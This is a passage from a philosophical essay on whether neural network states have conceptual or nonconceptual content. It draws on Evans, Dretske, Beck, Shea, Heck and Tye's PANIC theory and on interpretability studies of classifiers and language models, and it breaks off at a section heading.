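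Swapping the representations of "France" and "China" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave evidence more favourable to the view that networks possess concepts. This one change altered several different answers, as we would expect if a single representation contributed to all of them. The method worked less well for things other than countries, so it is unclear how many of the model's representations can be reused this widely.

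### Concepts as roles

Another argument for conceptual content relies on conceptual role semantics, the theory that a symbol gets its meaning from its role in a larger system rather than from a direct connection with the world. Knowing about postage stamps, for example, is largely knowing how they relate to letters, payment and the postal service. In 2022 Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that language models capture important aspects of meaning because their internal states have the right relations to one another. *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, a later paper by Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, develops this view.

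Piantadosi and colleagues illustrate the idea with a computer that has only whole numbers. A programmer can make it handle fractions by representing each one as a pair and adding pairs by the rule

(*a*, *b*) + (*c*, *d*) = (*ad* + *cb*, *bd*).

Adding (1, 2) and (1, 3) gives (1 × 3 + 1 × 2, 2 × 3), or (5, 6), which is correct for a half and a third. The first number in each pair counts as the numerator only because of what the computer does with it. The rule for addition distinguishes the two positions, but the rule for multiplication treats them alike, so multiplication alone wouldn't settle which number is the numerator.

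A network's vectors could similarly acquire meaning from the distances between them and the operations that apply to them. In some models of word meaning, subtracting the vector for "car" from the vector for "cars" and adding the vector for "apple" gives approximately the vector for "apples", so the difference between singular and plural can be reused with other nouns. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that this way of finding analogies has flaws. But they also point to methods that encode trees, logical formulas and whole programming languages in vectors, so they see no reason to choose between vectors and recombinable concepts.

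One reply is that role gives content to too many states for it to distinguish *conceptual* content. The location codes in Chrisley and Holland's network have a role, and so does a feature that detects edges. If any role in a computation made a state conceptual, a network could have no nonconceptual states with content. A defender can restrict the claim to the right sort of role, such as one that supports free recombination and inference, but whether a network has concepts then depends on the results of the recombination experiments.

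A concept's role also leaves it unclear what the concept is about. Two systems with exactly the same internal relations would have the same concepts, even if one had developed among stamps and the other among tokens that people exchange in the same pattern. Piantadosi and colleagues describe their view as close to semantic internalism, which accepts this result. Someone who thinks concepts must refer to things in the world will want a further condition, such as a function established by training. Without one, the theory might show that a network's states are organised as concepts are, but not whether they have accuracy conditions.

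### Features that unify

Beckmann and Queloz make a more limited claim, based on the demand for unity. Texts refer to the Golden Gate Bridge in many ways, and a model that connects these descriptions will predict what follows them better than one that doesn't. Training therefore favors developing a single feature that all these descriptions activate. Beckmann and Queloz call this conceptual understanding and treat it as the lowest of three levels. The next is representing facts that connect such features, for example that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and the highest is finding a principle that unifies many facts.

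Their evidence also supports the specific label over a general one for bridges, since the feature responds only weakly to other bridges. Amplifying the feature changes what the model writes, which shows that it affects the output. Beckmann and Queloz also note that sparse autoencoders can split or merge a model's real features, so a feature's unity may sometimes come from the method that found it.

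Even where the unity is genuine, it isn't enough for having a concept by Evans's standard, just as hearing the difference between "r" and "l" isn't. The effect of amplifying the feature provides little further evidence. When the model calls the bridge a food at McDonald's, the feature is affecting a subject where it doesn't belong. Recombination would require it to contribute appropriately to thoughts about the bridge's colour, its length or the people who built it.

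Beckmann and Queloz don't claim that the model's understanding is like ours, and they emphasise that models often use several parallel mechanisms for the same task. If unity is the standard, they have a good case that some network content is conceptual. Their higher levels of understanding are also relevant to the stricter standard, because connecting the feature for Michael Jordan with the feature for basketball already requires using the two together.

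### When recombination fails

Jacob Beck runs the test in the other direction in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought* (2012), arguing from a failure to recombine that some states in animals and people have nonconceptual content. His argument concerns analog magnitude states, which represent quantities approximately. How well a creature can compare two quantities using these states depends on the ratio between them.

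Suppose a pigeon can tell two numbers of pecks apart only if the larger is at least a quarter greater than the smaller. It can represent 40 pecks as fewer than 50, and 48 as fewer than 60. But it cannot represent 48 as fewer than 50, even though it represents both numbers and the relation in the other two cases. If these states had conceptual content, the generality constraint would require the pigeon to be able to represent the third case too. Beck concludes that their content is nonconceptual, and that whether a state has such content is largely an empirical question about the structure of the underlying representations.

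One could reply that the pigeon has the representations and merely fails to compare them accurately. Fodor and Pylyshyn give the same kind of defence for difficult sentences, but it seems weaker here, because more time or a better memory would not remove the limit if the representations themselves are too imprecise. Another reply is that "48" is the wrong way to specify the pigeon's content. If the state only represents *about* 48 pecks, there may be no definite thought that the pigeon fails to have. But anyone who gives this reply concedes much of what Beck wants, because they no longer describe the state with the concepts that people use for exact numbers.

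A network state that doesn't recombine might have no content at all, so inferring that its content is nonconceptual requires the further premise that it has content. Beck can assume that the pigeon represents quantities because its behaviour is hard to explain otherwise. For a hidden vector, that premise needs a separate argument, such as Shea's appeal to the functions that training establishes.

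Passing the test of recombination does not always show that a state is conceptual, either. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea discusses the dance a honeybee uses to tell others in the hive where to find nectar. One aspect of the dance represents direction and another represents distance, and any direction can go with any distance. This is real recombination, but Shea classifies the dance as nonconceptual because its range is very narrow and each aspect has a complete condition of correctness by itself. If the part that represents distance were too indistinct to read, the dance would still represent the direction of the nectar.

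A concept, such as the concept of John, is neither correct nor incorrect until a thinker combines it with something else, as when she thinks that John is angry. Shea calls such elements unsaturated, and he thinks some nonconceptual systems may come close to having them. When a rat plans a route, the activity of a single place cell may not represent anything complete on its own, while the joint activity of two cells represents that one place is near another. But the rat's map can combine representations of places only with each other.

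Partial recombination can therefore mean two things. A system might combine elements that are each complete messages, as the bee does. Adding another element to the dance, such as the quality of the nectar, would make it more informative but bring it no closer to having concepts. Or a system might have unsaturated elements, which are incomplete on their own, but combine them only within a limited range or unreliably. It seems reasonable to call these partial concepts, as Cussins would, since widening the range or improving the reliability would eventually produce the full ability. Those who treat Evans's constraint as a necessary truth about thought can still hold that anything less is nonconceptual, but they need to say how much failure the constraint allows, because people don't satisfy it perfectly either.

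An image network with separate features for stripes and fur resembles the bee, because each feature can be right or wrong by itself and activating both doesn't represent the fur as striped. A language model that binds Ann to pie is closer to having partial concepts, because "Ann" contributes to what is true or false without being true or false by itself. The Golden Gate Bridge feature could be of either kind. Researchers could test this by swapping it for another bridge's feature and checking whether the model's answers about colour, length and builder all change to match.

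## Fine-grained and analog representation in networks

An inability to recombine its representations would be a limitation of a network, but there is also a more positive case for nonconceptual content, based on how networks represent things. A photograph of a cup of coffee shows roughly how much coffee is in the cup, as well as that there is some. Many philosophers think that perception is similarly rich in detail, and the hidden states of networks seem to be too.

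### Analog and digital form

The best-known account of this difference comes from Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*. A signal carries the information that something is F in digital form if the only information it carries about that thing is that it is F and whatever follows from that. It carries the information in analog form if it also carries more specific information about the thing. For example, the sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries, in digital form, the information that the cup has coffee in it. A photograph carries the same information in analog form, because it also shows the cup's size, shape and colour.

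"Analog" usually means continuous and "digital" means discrete, but Dretske deliberately uses the words differently. A network running on an ordinary computer isn't analog in the usual sense, because the computer stores each activation as one of a finite number of values. Its states can still carry information in analog form in Dretske's sense.

Dretske illustrates the conversion from analog to digital form with a speedometer connected to a device that plays four tones. The vehicle has 100 possible speeds, from 0 to 99 miles per hour, and the third tone sounds whenever the speed is between 25 and 49. At 43 miles per hour, the pointer carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information about the speed. The tone carries only 2 bits, because it narrows the 100 possibilities to 25. Both carry the information that the speed is between 25 and 49, the pointer in analog form and the tone in digital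 form. The device sorts speeds into kinds by playing the same tone at 32 as at 43. Dretske thinks that applying a concept is essentially a conversion like this one, although a thinker, unlike the device, can learn new conversions.

Nonconceptualists have used the distinction between analog and digital representation to argue that perception and belief have different kinds of content. However, analog form by itself doesn't make content nonconceptual. On Dretske's definition, a signal carries its most specific information about a thing in digital form and any less specific information in analog form. The sentence "This figure is a square" therefore carries in analog form the information that the figure is a rectangle, but nobody would conclude that the sentence has nonconceptual content.

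### A classifier with 1,000 labels

A hypothetical image classifier with 1,000 labels gives the label "coffee mug" to two photographs. They show the same mug in the same position, but it is red27 in one and red29, a slightly stronger red, in the other. To trace this difference through the classifier, we can assume that its last hidden layer has two units, one that responds to mug-like shapes and one that responds to red. The raw score for "coffee mug" is twice the shape unit's activation, the score for "teapot" is equal to the shape unit's activation, and the score for "strawberry" is twice the red unit's activation. The classifier converts these scores into probabilities, and we can ignore the other 997 labels.

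| Stage | Mug in red27 | Mug in red29 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.6) |
| Raw scores for mug, teapot and strawberry | 4, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 1.2 |
| Probabilities for mug, teapot and strawberry | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 0.836, 0.113, 0.051 |
| Label | Coffee mug | Coffee mug |

The pixels carry information about the mug's colour, its position and the background. By the last hidden layer, the position is gone but a measure of redness remains. The output probabilities still differ between the photographs, because a redder mug looks slightly more like a strawberry. The label discards this difference, since it depends only on which probability is highest. One of 1,000 labels can carry at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, while an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three 8-bit colour values per pixel, can carry about 1.2 million.

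In his *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), Dretske holds that a signal carries the information that something is F only if, given the signal, the probability that it is F is 1. With a lower threshold, he argues, a signal could carry the information that a thing is F and the information that it is G, but not the information that it is both. By Dretske's standard, the label doesn't carry the information that there is a mug if the classifier sometimes calls a teapot a mug. The hidden vector carries information about the colours in the image, but it carries information about the mug's real shade only if the lighting is fixed, since red27 in one light can produce the same pixels as red29 in another.

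Like mere correlation, information in Dretske's sense isn't enough for content, because it cannot be false.

### The grain of the vector and the grain of the content

The classifier's hidden vectors differ for red27 and red29, and it has no concepts of those shades, but this is not enough to show that it represents them nonconceptually. The original argument from fineness of grain began with a woman to whom two paint chips looked different, whereas we know only that the classifier's vectors differ. If every difference between vectors were a difference in content, the classifier would represent every speck of dust on the lens, because changing almost any pixel changes the hidden vectors a little.

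On a theory like Shea's, how specific a state's content is depends on how the network uses the state. Redness helps the classifier distinguish strawberries from other things, so the second unit plausibly represents how red the image is. Whether its content distinguishes red27 from red29 depends on whether such small differences ever help the classifier find the right label. If they don't, the content may be no more specific than "fairly red", however precise the number is. Even if they do, the argument establishes only that the classifier can be in the state without having the concepts, which is the state view.

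Kelly's re-identification test was supposed to show whether someone has a demonstrative concept of a shade. It would be pointless to show the classifier the same photograph twice and check that the vectors match, because with fixed weights they always will. A researcher could use the match to re-identify the shade, but the classifier keeps no record of the first photograph to compare with the second. The test needs a network that has a memory and can report whether two colours are the same:

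1. Show the network two similar chips together, and check that it reliably reports a difference.
2. Show one chip, remove it, and then show either the same chip or the other one.
3. Ask whether the shade is the same as before, and repeat this many times.
4. If the answers are no better than chance, check whether the hidden vectors for the two chips still differed when the network received them.

A network that succeeded when the chips were shown together but failed after the delay would be like the person Kelly imagined. But a language model that accepts images can usually draw on the activation vectors for an earlier image while that image remains in its context, so asking about the image later is like letting Kelly's subject look back at the first chip. To run the delayed test, researchers would have to delete the image and leave only whatever the model had recorded about it.

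### Learning what to ignore

Dretske describes a child who sees daffodils but doesn't yet know that they are daffodils. Her eyesight may be better than her teacher's, so she has enough information, but she needs to learn to extract one piece of it and ignore the rest.

Roskies's 2008 argument for nonconceptual content concerns how people acquire observational concepts, such as the concept *red*. They do so partly by having perceptual experiences, but this explanation would be circular if those experiences already required the concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Roskies rejects the alternative, that the concepts are innate, as an unacceptable form of nativism.

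Convolutional networks provide an example of how such learning could work. In *Deep Learning*, Cameron Buckner explains how they combine three operations:

- A filter measures how well each small patch of the image matches a pattern, such as a vertical line.
- A second unit passes the result on only if it exceeds a threshold.
- A max-pooling unit receives several of these results and passes on only the largest.

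A pooling unit might receive input from a vertical-line filter and a horizontal-line filter. A vertical line gives 0.9 and 0.1, and a horizontal line gives 0.1 and 0.9. The pooling unit passes on the larger value, 0.9, in both cases, so the next layer receives the information that there is a line but not which way it runs. Repeating these operations over many layers lets the network filter out nuisance variation, meaning differences in position, size or pose that don't matter for the task. Buckner argued in 2018 that classical empiricists relied on this kind of abstraction but could not explain it.

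A network can learn to recognise daffodils without starting with anything specific to daffodils, which makes the nativist alternative to Roskies's conclusion less attractive. Buckner points out that some assumptions are built into the network's architecture, namely that a feature can occur anywhere in an image and that complex features consist of simpler ones. These assumptions are very general, and neither amounts to having a concept of a flower. But, as with Beck's argument about pigeons, applying Roskies's argument to a network also requires showing that its early states have content.

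Critics influenced by the philosopher W. V. Quine object that abstraction of this kind never produces concepts, only amalgams of similarity. Edmund Husserl made a related objection to the empiricists. A red triangle resembles a red square in one respect and a green triangle in another. Someone with the concept *red* grasps the one respect in which all red things are alike. According to the critics, a network can only group the red triangle with images that resemble it, and those images resemble one another in many respects. Grouping the groups gives similarities among similarities, but never isolates a single shared property. Quine also thought that representing objects requires being able to tell one from two and to recognize the same thing again. On this view, a network without these abilities represents at most something red-like and triangle-like.

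The regress isn't convincing. The network's weights determine which resemblances affect its output, so it doesn't need to represent a respect of similarity to sort images by it. The pooling unit in the example gave exactly the same output for two different lines. The critics may still be right that an image classifier has nothing that works like identity or counting. If so, its states have no conceptual content by Quine's standard, but they could have the kind of content that Cussins and Shea compare to feature-placing, so a nonconceptualist can accept this objection.

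### Surfaces around a camera

A perceiver can have an experience with Peacocke's scenario content by representing surfaces at points around her, without identifying any objects. A network that estimates depth gives each pixel of a photograph a distance from the camera, and we can turn its output into a scenario. We put the origin at the camera, with axes pointing forwards, right and up. If a pixel lies 30 degrees to the right, at the height of the camera, and the network's estimate is 2 metres, there should be a surface about 1.73 metres forwards (2 × cos 30°) and 1 metre to the right (2 × sin 30°). Differences between neighbouring estimates give the surface's orientation. The output is correct if the space in front of the camera is filled out in one of the ways that fit these values, whatever is behind the surfaces.

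The estimate is in metres, whereas Peacocke thinks people see something as being a certain distance away without seeing that distance in any unit. But the choice of unit makes no difference to the scenario.

More importantly, Peacocke's axes belong to the perceiver's body. "Left" has a significance for someone who can reach and turn that it lacks for a network processing photographs on a server. If a robot used the same estimates to steer, the axes would be connected with its movements, and it would be a better candidate for scenario content.

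So far this concerns the output, which training compares with measured distances. To have the same kind of content, a hidden state would need to specify an arrangement of surfaces that later layers use. The best candidate may be a hidden state in a network that receives several photographs of a room and predicts how the room will look from a new position. If all the network's information about the room passes through one hidden vector, and that vector places the table too close to the wall, the predicted picture will be wrong.

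Researchers can also measure how easily continuous properties, such as position and orientation, can be decoded from activation vectors. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of this and shows that decoding is more efficient when the sets of vectors corresponding to different ranges of a property are smaller and have fewer dimensions. Like a probe, this measure shows what information a decoder could extract, but not whether the network's later layers use it.

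Heck describes how depth perception could fail to satisfy the generality constraint. A visual system might explicitly compare distances only between things close together in the visual field. It could then represent *a* as closer than *b*, and *b* as closer than *c*, but not *a* as closer than *c*. A thinker could work out the third fact from the other two, but this would be a further step. Heck made up the example and doesn't claim that human vision works this way. The early layers of a convolutional network, where each unit receives input from only a small patch of the image, could well work this way. If a layer compared depths only within such patches, its content would be nonconceptual on Heck's account because of how the layer represents depth, not merely because the network lacks a concept of distance.

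### Curves in activation space

A single direction in activation space is a natural way to represent something that can be more or less present, such as fur. It is less suitable for a property with many values, such as the number of characters in a line of text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that a language model represents this number as a position on a curve. The researchers found ten features spaced along the curve, with only two or three neighbouring features active at a time. Mixtures of these features were enough to reconstruct 150 data points well. If, hypothetically, neighbouring features corresponded to 40 and 55 characters, a mixture of 60 per cent of the first and 40 per cent of the second could represent 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 55 = 46 characters.

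This is a better example of fine-grained content than the two red mugs. The positions between the features correspond to counts between 40 and 55, and a model must distinguish those counts to determine whether the next word will fit on the line.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares such curves with a model's output. For sequences such as the days of the week, the researchers reduced activation vectors from layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B to 64 dimensions. They averaged the vectors for each correct answer, such as Wednesday, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They also fitted a curve to the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers. Distances along the first curve correlated strongly with distances along the second, while straight-line distances between activation vectors correlated less well. Chrisley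 and Holland had likewise found that the straight-line distance between two location codes did not reliably indicate whether the codes had the same effects.

The curves also affect what a model does. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), researchers gradually moved a model's activation vectors along such curves while it described temperatures in words or named the colours of hex codes. The model's answers changed smoothly and predictably. There are about 16.8 million six-character hex codes, and converting them into a much smaller number of colour names resembles Dretske's conversion of speeds into tones.

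Hex codes also raise a problem for the argument from fineness of grain. A model that can write a hex code can refer to one exact shade and use the same code in many other sentences. It arguably has a concept for each of the 16.8 million colours that hex codes can specify, which the woman looking at the paint chips did not have.

Other continuous properties are easy to read from the vectors. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) used probes to identify the mean of a normal distribution from a language model's activations. The probes were right 87 per cent of the time at the first layer and 99 per cent at layer 15.

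The days of the week show why a continuous vehicle isn't enough for nonconceptual content. The vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday lie on a smooth curve, but there is no day between them for an intermediate point to represent. The concept of Wednesday could have a position on such a curve in someone's brain and still be a concept. Networks that sort things into separate categories can also have continuous states. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) describes a network with a single hidden layer that was trained on ten categories and learned them. The activity in that layer amounted to a position in a space of only a few dimensions. A curve is therefore relevant to whether content is nonconceptual only if its intermediate points have intermediate contents. Even then, as with hex codes, the model may have concepts for those contents.

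### Units tuned to number

Heck distinguishes explicit from implicit representation. Information that perception represents explicitly is available as input to further processing, while implicit information has to be worked out. In Heck's example, someone who sees six coasters on a table may have to count them to find out how many there are, so the number seems to be at most implicit in her experience.

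In 2019 Khaled Nasr and colleagues reported that a vision network that had learned to recognise objects, not to count, contained units tuned to the number of items in an image. Each of these units responds most strongly to one number. A tuning curve shows a unit's average activation for each number, and *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026) measures the unit's selectivity by dividing the curve's standard deviation by its mean. For example, a unit with average activations of 0, 1, 4, 1 and 0 for one to five dots has a selectivity of about 1.2, while a unit that responds equally to every number has a selectivity of 0.

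The researchers counted a unit as number-selective if its selectivity was above the 90th percentile. About a tenth of the units in almost any network will meet this criterion, so we learn little from finding them.

Units tuned to number also appear in untrained networks, as Gwangsu Kim and colleagues reported in 2021. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) compared an untrained version of AlexNet, an image classifier, with one trained on natural images. Both contained units tuned to number, even when the researchers controlled for the size of the dots, their total area and how far they spread. On a test of telling numbers apart, where chance was 50 per cent, the untrained network scored 79.5 to 84.7 per cent, depending on the images. Training added only 0.9 to 6.4 percentage points. The networks differed more clearly when number conflicted with another quantity, such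 as when the group with fewer dots covered a larger area.

On Shea's theory, the untrained network's units do not represent number, because nothing has given the network the function of tracking it. The trained network is a better candidate for representing number. The conflict test is the most relevant evidence, because it separates responding to number from responding to quantities that usually vary with it. But this network was not trained to count either, so one would still have to show that tracking number helps it classify photographs.

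*NumerosityVLM* (2026) tested models that combine a vision network with a language model, using 10,800 artificial images. Probes detected number in the early layers of the vision networks, and the models differed mainly in how they later produced an answer in words. A model that counts badly may therefore resemble Dretske's child, who takes in the relevant information but cannot extract it. But the researchers describe their evidence as correlational, so it doesn't establish that the language model would use the information if it could. To show that the early states are also *nonconceptual*, one could look for failures of recombination like those Beck finds in pigeons.

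### Cognitive maps

Tolman suggested in the 1940s that rats have cognitive maps, which would explain how they can get around obstacles and take shortcuts through places they have never crossed. A cognitive map gives an animal information about its own location and the locations of landmarks. Schwartz and Fresco give two empirical arguments that these maps are probably nonconceptual in mammals, both on the grounds that the maps seem to have a different representational structure from beliefs and desires. *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* points out that a map can have structure, and even be compositional, without being like a language. The paper also notes that researchers still disagree about whether rats use the maps in their hippocampus to navigate.

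One objection is that maps are more like sentences than this suggests. A church symbol on a map attributes a property to a place, much as a predicate does. People can also reason with maps and sentences together. If someone tells you that the treasure is under the northernmost church, you can use a map to work out where to dig. Elisabeth Camp's *Thinking with maps* (2007) questions the assumption that thought must be like language, and considers whether thinking could take place in maps. If it could, map-like structure would not rule out conceptual content.

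Researchers also apply the idea of a map to things other than space. *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps* (2022) describes memories as organised by meaning as well as by space and time. A mental map that put *robin* near *canary* and far from *hammer* would be a map of concepts.

Schwartz and Fresco's argument concerns mammals, and whether it extends to a trained network depends on what kind of map the network has. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* compares people with networks that learn from rewards which actions to take, and finds that both combine two strategies. A vector-based strategy uses the direction and distance of the goal. If the goal is three streets east and four streets north, the agent can head straight for it, five street-lengths away, without having taken that route before. A transition-based strategy uses a record of which places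 lead directly to which others.

Heck's argument that maps are nonconceptual depends on their not dividing naturally into statements. It applies better to a record of directions and distances than to a record of transitions, which divides naturally into statements such as "the station leads to the square", any of which can be deleted without affecting the rest. A record of transitions is closer to a list of beliefs, although its parts would still have to recombine in the right way for its content to be conceptual. A network that encodes directions and distances is therefore a better candidate for map-like nonconceptual content. If it also steers by that code, unlike Chrisley and Holland's network, it meets one of the conditions that made the mammalian case persuasive.

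### Format and content

A photograph, a diagram and a sentence can all represent coffee in a cup, but they differ in format, the form a representation takes. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani ask what formats are and what they are good for, both in layers of neural networks and in areas of the brain.

In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), Ned Block argues that perception is iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional. Roughly, a representation is iconic if differences in it mirror differences in what it represents, as the height of a thermometer's column mirrors the temperature. A nonpropositional representation doesn't have the structure of a statement, and a nonconceptual one doesn't have constituents that work as concepts do in reasoning. Block treats these as separate properties. He supports the claim that perception is nonconceptual partly with evidence that infants see colours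 as falling into categories at an age when they don't seem to use colour concepts in thinking. If iconic format guaranteed nonconceptual content, he wouldn't need this evidence. The curve for the days of the week is somewhat iconic, since nearby points correspond to nearby days, but that doesn't show that the model has no concept of Wednesday.

The supposed differences between perceptual and conceptual content might all be differences of format. If beliefs are like sentences and perceptions are like pictures, this might explain why only beliefs recombine freely, whatever kind of content each has. Heck replies that this explanation is incomplete. Suppose someone's cognitive map has a marker for her keys, and she moves the marker from the kitchen to the hall. This explains why she now looks for her keys in the hall, but only because the marker represents her keys and its position represents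 where they are. The map's structure affects what she does by affecting what the map represents, so a description of its content should reflect that structure.

Heck's reply suggests how to tell when an analog vehicle in a network matters for content. In the example of the two red mugs, the difference between the hidden vectors has no effect on the label, so there is no reason to attribute different contents to them. But if moving a position on the character-count curve slightly makes the model end the line a few characters earlier or later, the position does matter for content, because its effect depends on the count it represents. To show that this content is also nonconceptual, researchers would have to find that the model can use the position to fit words on a line but cannot freely combine it with other representations. For example, they could test whether the model can also use the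 position to judge that the line is longer than the title, or that it has twice as many characters as the line above.

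## What Tye's theory of consciousness requires of a network

Most people would agree that a wall thermometer represents the temperature without feeling warm or cold. A theory that explains experience as a kind of representation therefore needs conditions that distinguish experiences from other representations. Tye's theory has four, one of which is that the representation has nonconceptual content.

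### Experience as representation

Tye is a first-order representationalist. He holds that an experience's phenomenal character, or what it is like to have the experience, depends entirely on what the experience represents. Higher-order theories add that a state is conscious only if the person also represents herself as being in it. On Tye's view, an infant can consciously see a red ball even if she has no thoughts about her own seeing.

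Tye's main argument comes from introspection. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism*, Tye (2023) describes a straight pencil that looks bent because it is in water. If you try to examine your experience of it, you find only the pencil and the properties it appears to have, such as being bent. Tye concludes that these properties give the experience its character. He treats bodily feelings and emotions the same way. Thirst represents dryness in the mouth and throat, and fear represents bodily changes together with something threatening. Even if he is right about introspection, experiences might have features that it doesn't reveal.

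Representing something can't be enough for experience, because you keep your beliefs during dreamless sleep, when there is nothing it is like to have them.

### The four conditions

Tye's PANIC theory identifies phenomenal character with poised, abstract, nonconceptual, intentional content. He presented it in *Ten Problems of Consciousness* (1995) and again in *Consciousness, Color, and Content* (2000).

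Content is intentional if it is about something, whether or not things are as the content represents them. On Tye's tracking account, a state represents that P if, in optimal conditions, it occurs if and only if P, and because P. Seeing a pencil through water is not optimal, so a state that normally occurs when something bent is in view can occur when the pencil is straight. Someone who prefers Shea's theory of content could use it in place of Tye's tracking account and keep the rest of PANIC.

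Content is abstract if no particular object is part of it. If someone replaces the tomato in front of you with another that looks exactly the same, you experience a different tomato, but what the experience is like doesn't change. In *Nonconceptual Content, Richness, and Fineness of Grain*, Tye distinguishes two levels of content in such cases. Your experience is accurate at the first level only if this particular surface is red, and at the second if there is some red surface in front of you. A hallucination could share the second content, which is the one that matters for what the experience is like.

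Content is poised if it belongs to the output of a sensory system and stands ready to affect beliefs and desires directly, even if it doesn't always do so. George Sperling's experiment on visual memory, which Tye discusses, illustrates this. Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for 50 milliseconds. When he asked for as many letters as possible, they could name at most a third of them. When a tone just after the letters disappeared indicated which row to report, they typically named at least three of its four letters. They couldn't know beforehand which row the tone would indicate, so they must have briefly retained information about roughly nine of the twelve letters. Tye argues that this information was part of how the letters looked. Most of the letters never led to a belief about which letter was there, but the contents representing them were poised by the standard of PANIC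 because they would have led to such beliefs if the tone had drawn attention to their row.

Tye also uses poise to explain why he does not count every stage of vision as conscious. A state of early vision that registers a zero-crossing has nonconceptual content, because the average perceiver has no concept of a zero-crossing. The state is plausibly abstract and intentional too, but it only supplies information to later stages of visual processing. Even a vision scientist, who has the concept, can't form beliefs about the zero-crossings in her own visual system just by attending to what she sees. Tye takes a similar view of blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of the visual field but can often guess correctly what is there. Their visual systems have information about the object, but it doesn't lead them to form beliefs about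 the object as seeing it would.

### Why the content has to be nonconceptual

The remaining condition, as Tye first stated it, is that a person can have an experience without having concepts that match the features it represents. One of his reasons is that people see many more shades than they have concepts for. He also wants to allow that infants and animals have experiences. Tye calls it absurd to think a very small child needs the concept of a shade to experience a particular shade of red, and he suspects that some high school students don't have that concept. The condition also helps distinguish experiences from beliefs, which do require concepts.

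Sperling's experiment does not show that experience has nonconceptual content. It suggests that an experience can contain more information than a person can use in the time available, but all of that information could still be conceptual. The case for nonconceptual content depends on details that the experience itself cannot represent with concepts.

Tye argues that a disposition to use a concept in the right circumstances is not enough for having it. He uses Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. While still in the room, Mary is disposed to classify colour experiences using certain concepts once she has them, but she can't yet think with those concepts because she doesn't know what seeing colours is like. Tye offers this as an answer to conceptualists who might say that people have a concept for every shade, in the form of a built-in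 disposition to respond to it. If Tye is right, the many dispositions that training gives a network are not concepts either, unless the network can also use them in something like thought.

In his 1995 book, Tye also suggests that the vehicles of visual experience are like maps, while those of belief are more like sentences. The map is an array with a cell for each direction in which the perceiver can see, and each cell contains symbols for properties such as the distance, orientation and colour of the surface in that direction. A layer of a convolutional network is arranged similarly, since it records the activity of several features at each position in an image. But this similarity is between vehicles, and a network could store a grid of numbers without meeting any of Tye's conditions on content.

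### Properties without modes of presentation

Tye's original definition concerns what a person needs to have an experience, so it belongs to the state view. Tye later found such definitions unsatisfactory because they allow an experience and a thought to have exactly the same content. He proposed that experiences have "robustly" nonconceptual content, which differs in kind from the content of thoughts.

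According to Tye, two thoughts differ in content if their concepts present the same thing in different ways. For example, someone who doesn't know that coriander and cilantro are the same plant can think that coriander is a spice without thinking that cilantro is. Robustly nonconceptual content has no such differences. On the version Tye prefers, it consists of properties and relations in the world, sometimes together with particular objects, arranged into a possible state of affairs. Two experiences that represent the same properties in the same arrangement therefore have the same content. Philosophers call content of this kind Russellian, after Bertrand Russell.

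Tye describes such content as coarse-grained, meaning that it doesn't distinguish between ways of presenting the same property. This is compatible with the claim that experience is fine-grained. Red27 and red29 are different properties, so an experience of one has a different content from an experience of the other.

Tye argues for this view partly by challenging other nonconceptualists to explain what could produce a difference like the one between coriander and cilantro if having an experience doesn't involve using concepts. Peacocke would appeal to the ways people perceive properties, but Tye denies that properties look any way, so that a tomato can look red but its redness can't itself look some way.

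In Tye's account of the square and the diamond, the figure looks tilted in one case and upright in the other. He supports this account by comparing vision with touch. A box can look square and feel square, and these experiences are very different. We can explain the difference without supposing that squareness has separate visual and tactile modes of presentation, because vision also represents the box's colour and distance, while touch also represents its temperature and its contact with the body. Peacocke objected that floor tiles can look square without looking tilted. Tye replies that tiles look square only if they look symmetrical about a line through opposite sides. If the experience represents the direction of that line, it thereby represents the tiles as tilted.

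Tye discusses a similar case that Alex Byrne suggested to him. Nine dots can look like three rows of three or like three columns of three, but any pattern that has one of these properties has the other. Tye again replies that the experiences must differ in some other property they represent. For the square, symmetry gives us an independent reason to believe that there is such a property. But Tye could give the same reply to any example, so we need an independent reason in each case.

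### Whether subsymbolic features meet the condition

Suppose an early layer of an image network has a subsymbolic feature that responds to a particular shade. On the state view, one could argue as follows that it meets the nonconceptual condition:

1. The feature represents a surface as red27.
2. To specify this content accurately, one needs the concept *red27*.
3. The feature is subsymbolic, so it doesn't correspond to any concept that people use to describe the network's task.
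4. The network can therefore be in this state without possessing the concept *red27*.
5. So the state is nonconceptual.

Premise 1 needs support from a theory of content, and it is too specific if the network never uses small differences in shade. The step from 3 to 4 is invalid, because 3 is about people's concepts and 4 is about the network's. The argument would be easy to repair for an image classifier with no concepts, but harder for a language model that can write the hex code for a shade and so may have a concept of it. One would then have to show that the model could be in the same state without the concept, or that it doesn't exercise the concept in that state.

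On Tye's own view, the argument is shorter:

1. The feature represents a surface as red27.
2. This content consists of the property red27 and the location of the surface.
3. Nothing in the content depends on a way of thinking about red27.
4. So the content is robustly nonconceptual.

This condition doesn't depend on which concepts the network has. If content depends only on tracking, premise 3 is almost automatic, because coriander and cilantro are the same plant and a state that tracks one tracks the other. A language model's directions for the words "coriander" and "cilantro" would also track the same plant, even though the model might associate one word with British recipes and the other with American ones. All of a network's content would then be robustly nonconceptual, as would a thermometer's. The condition excludes some network states only if their roles in processing also contribute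 to their contents, as Tye thinks happens with human thoughts.

### A colour feature and the four conditions

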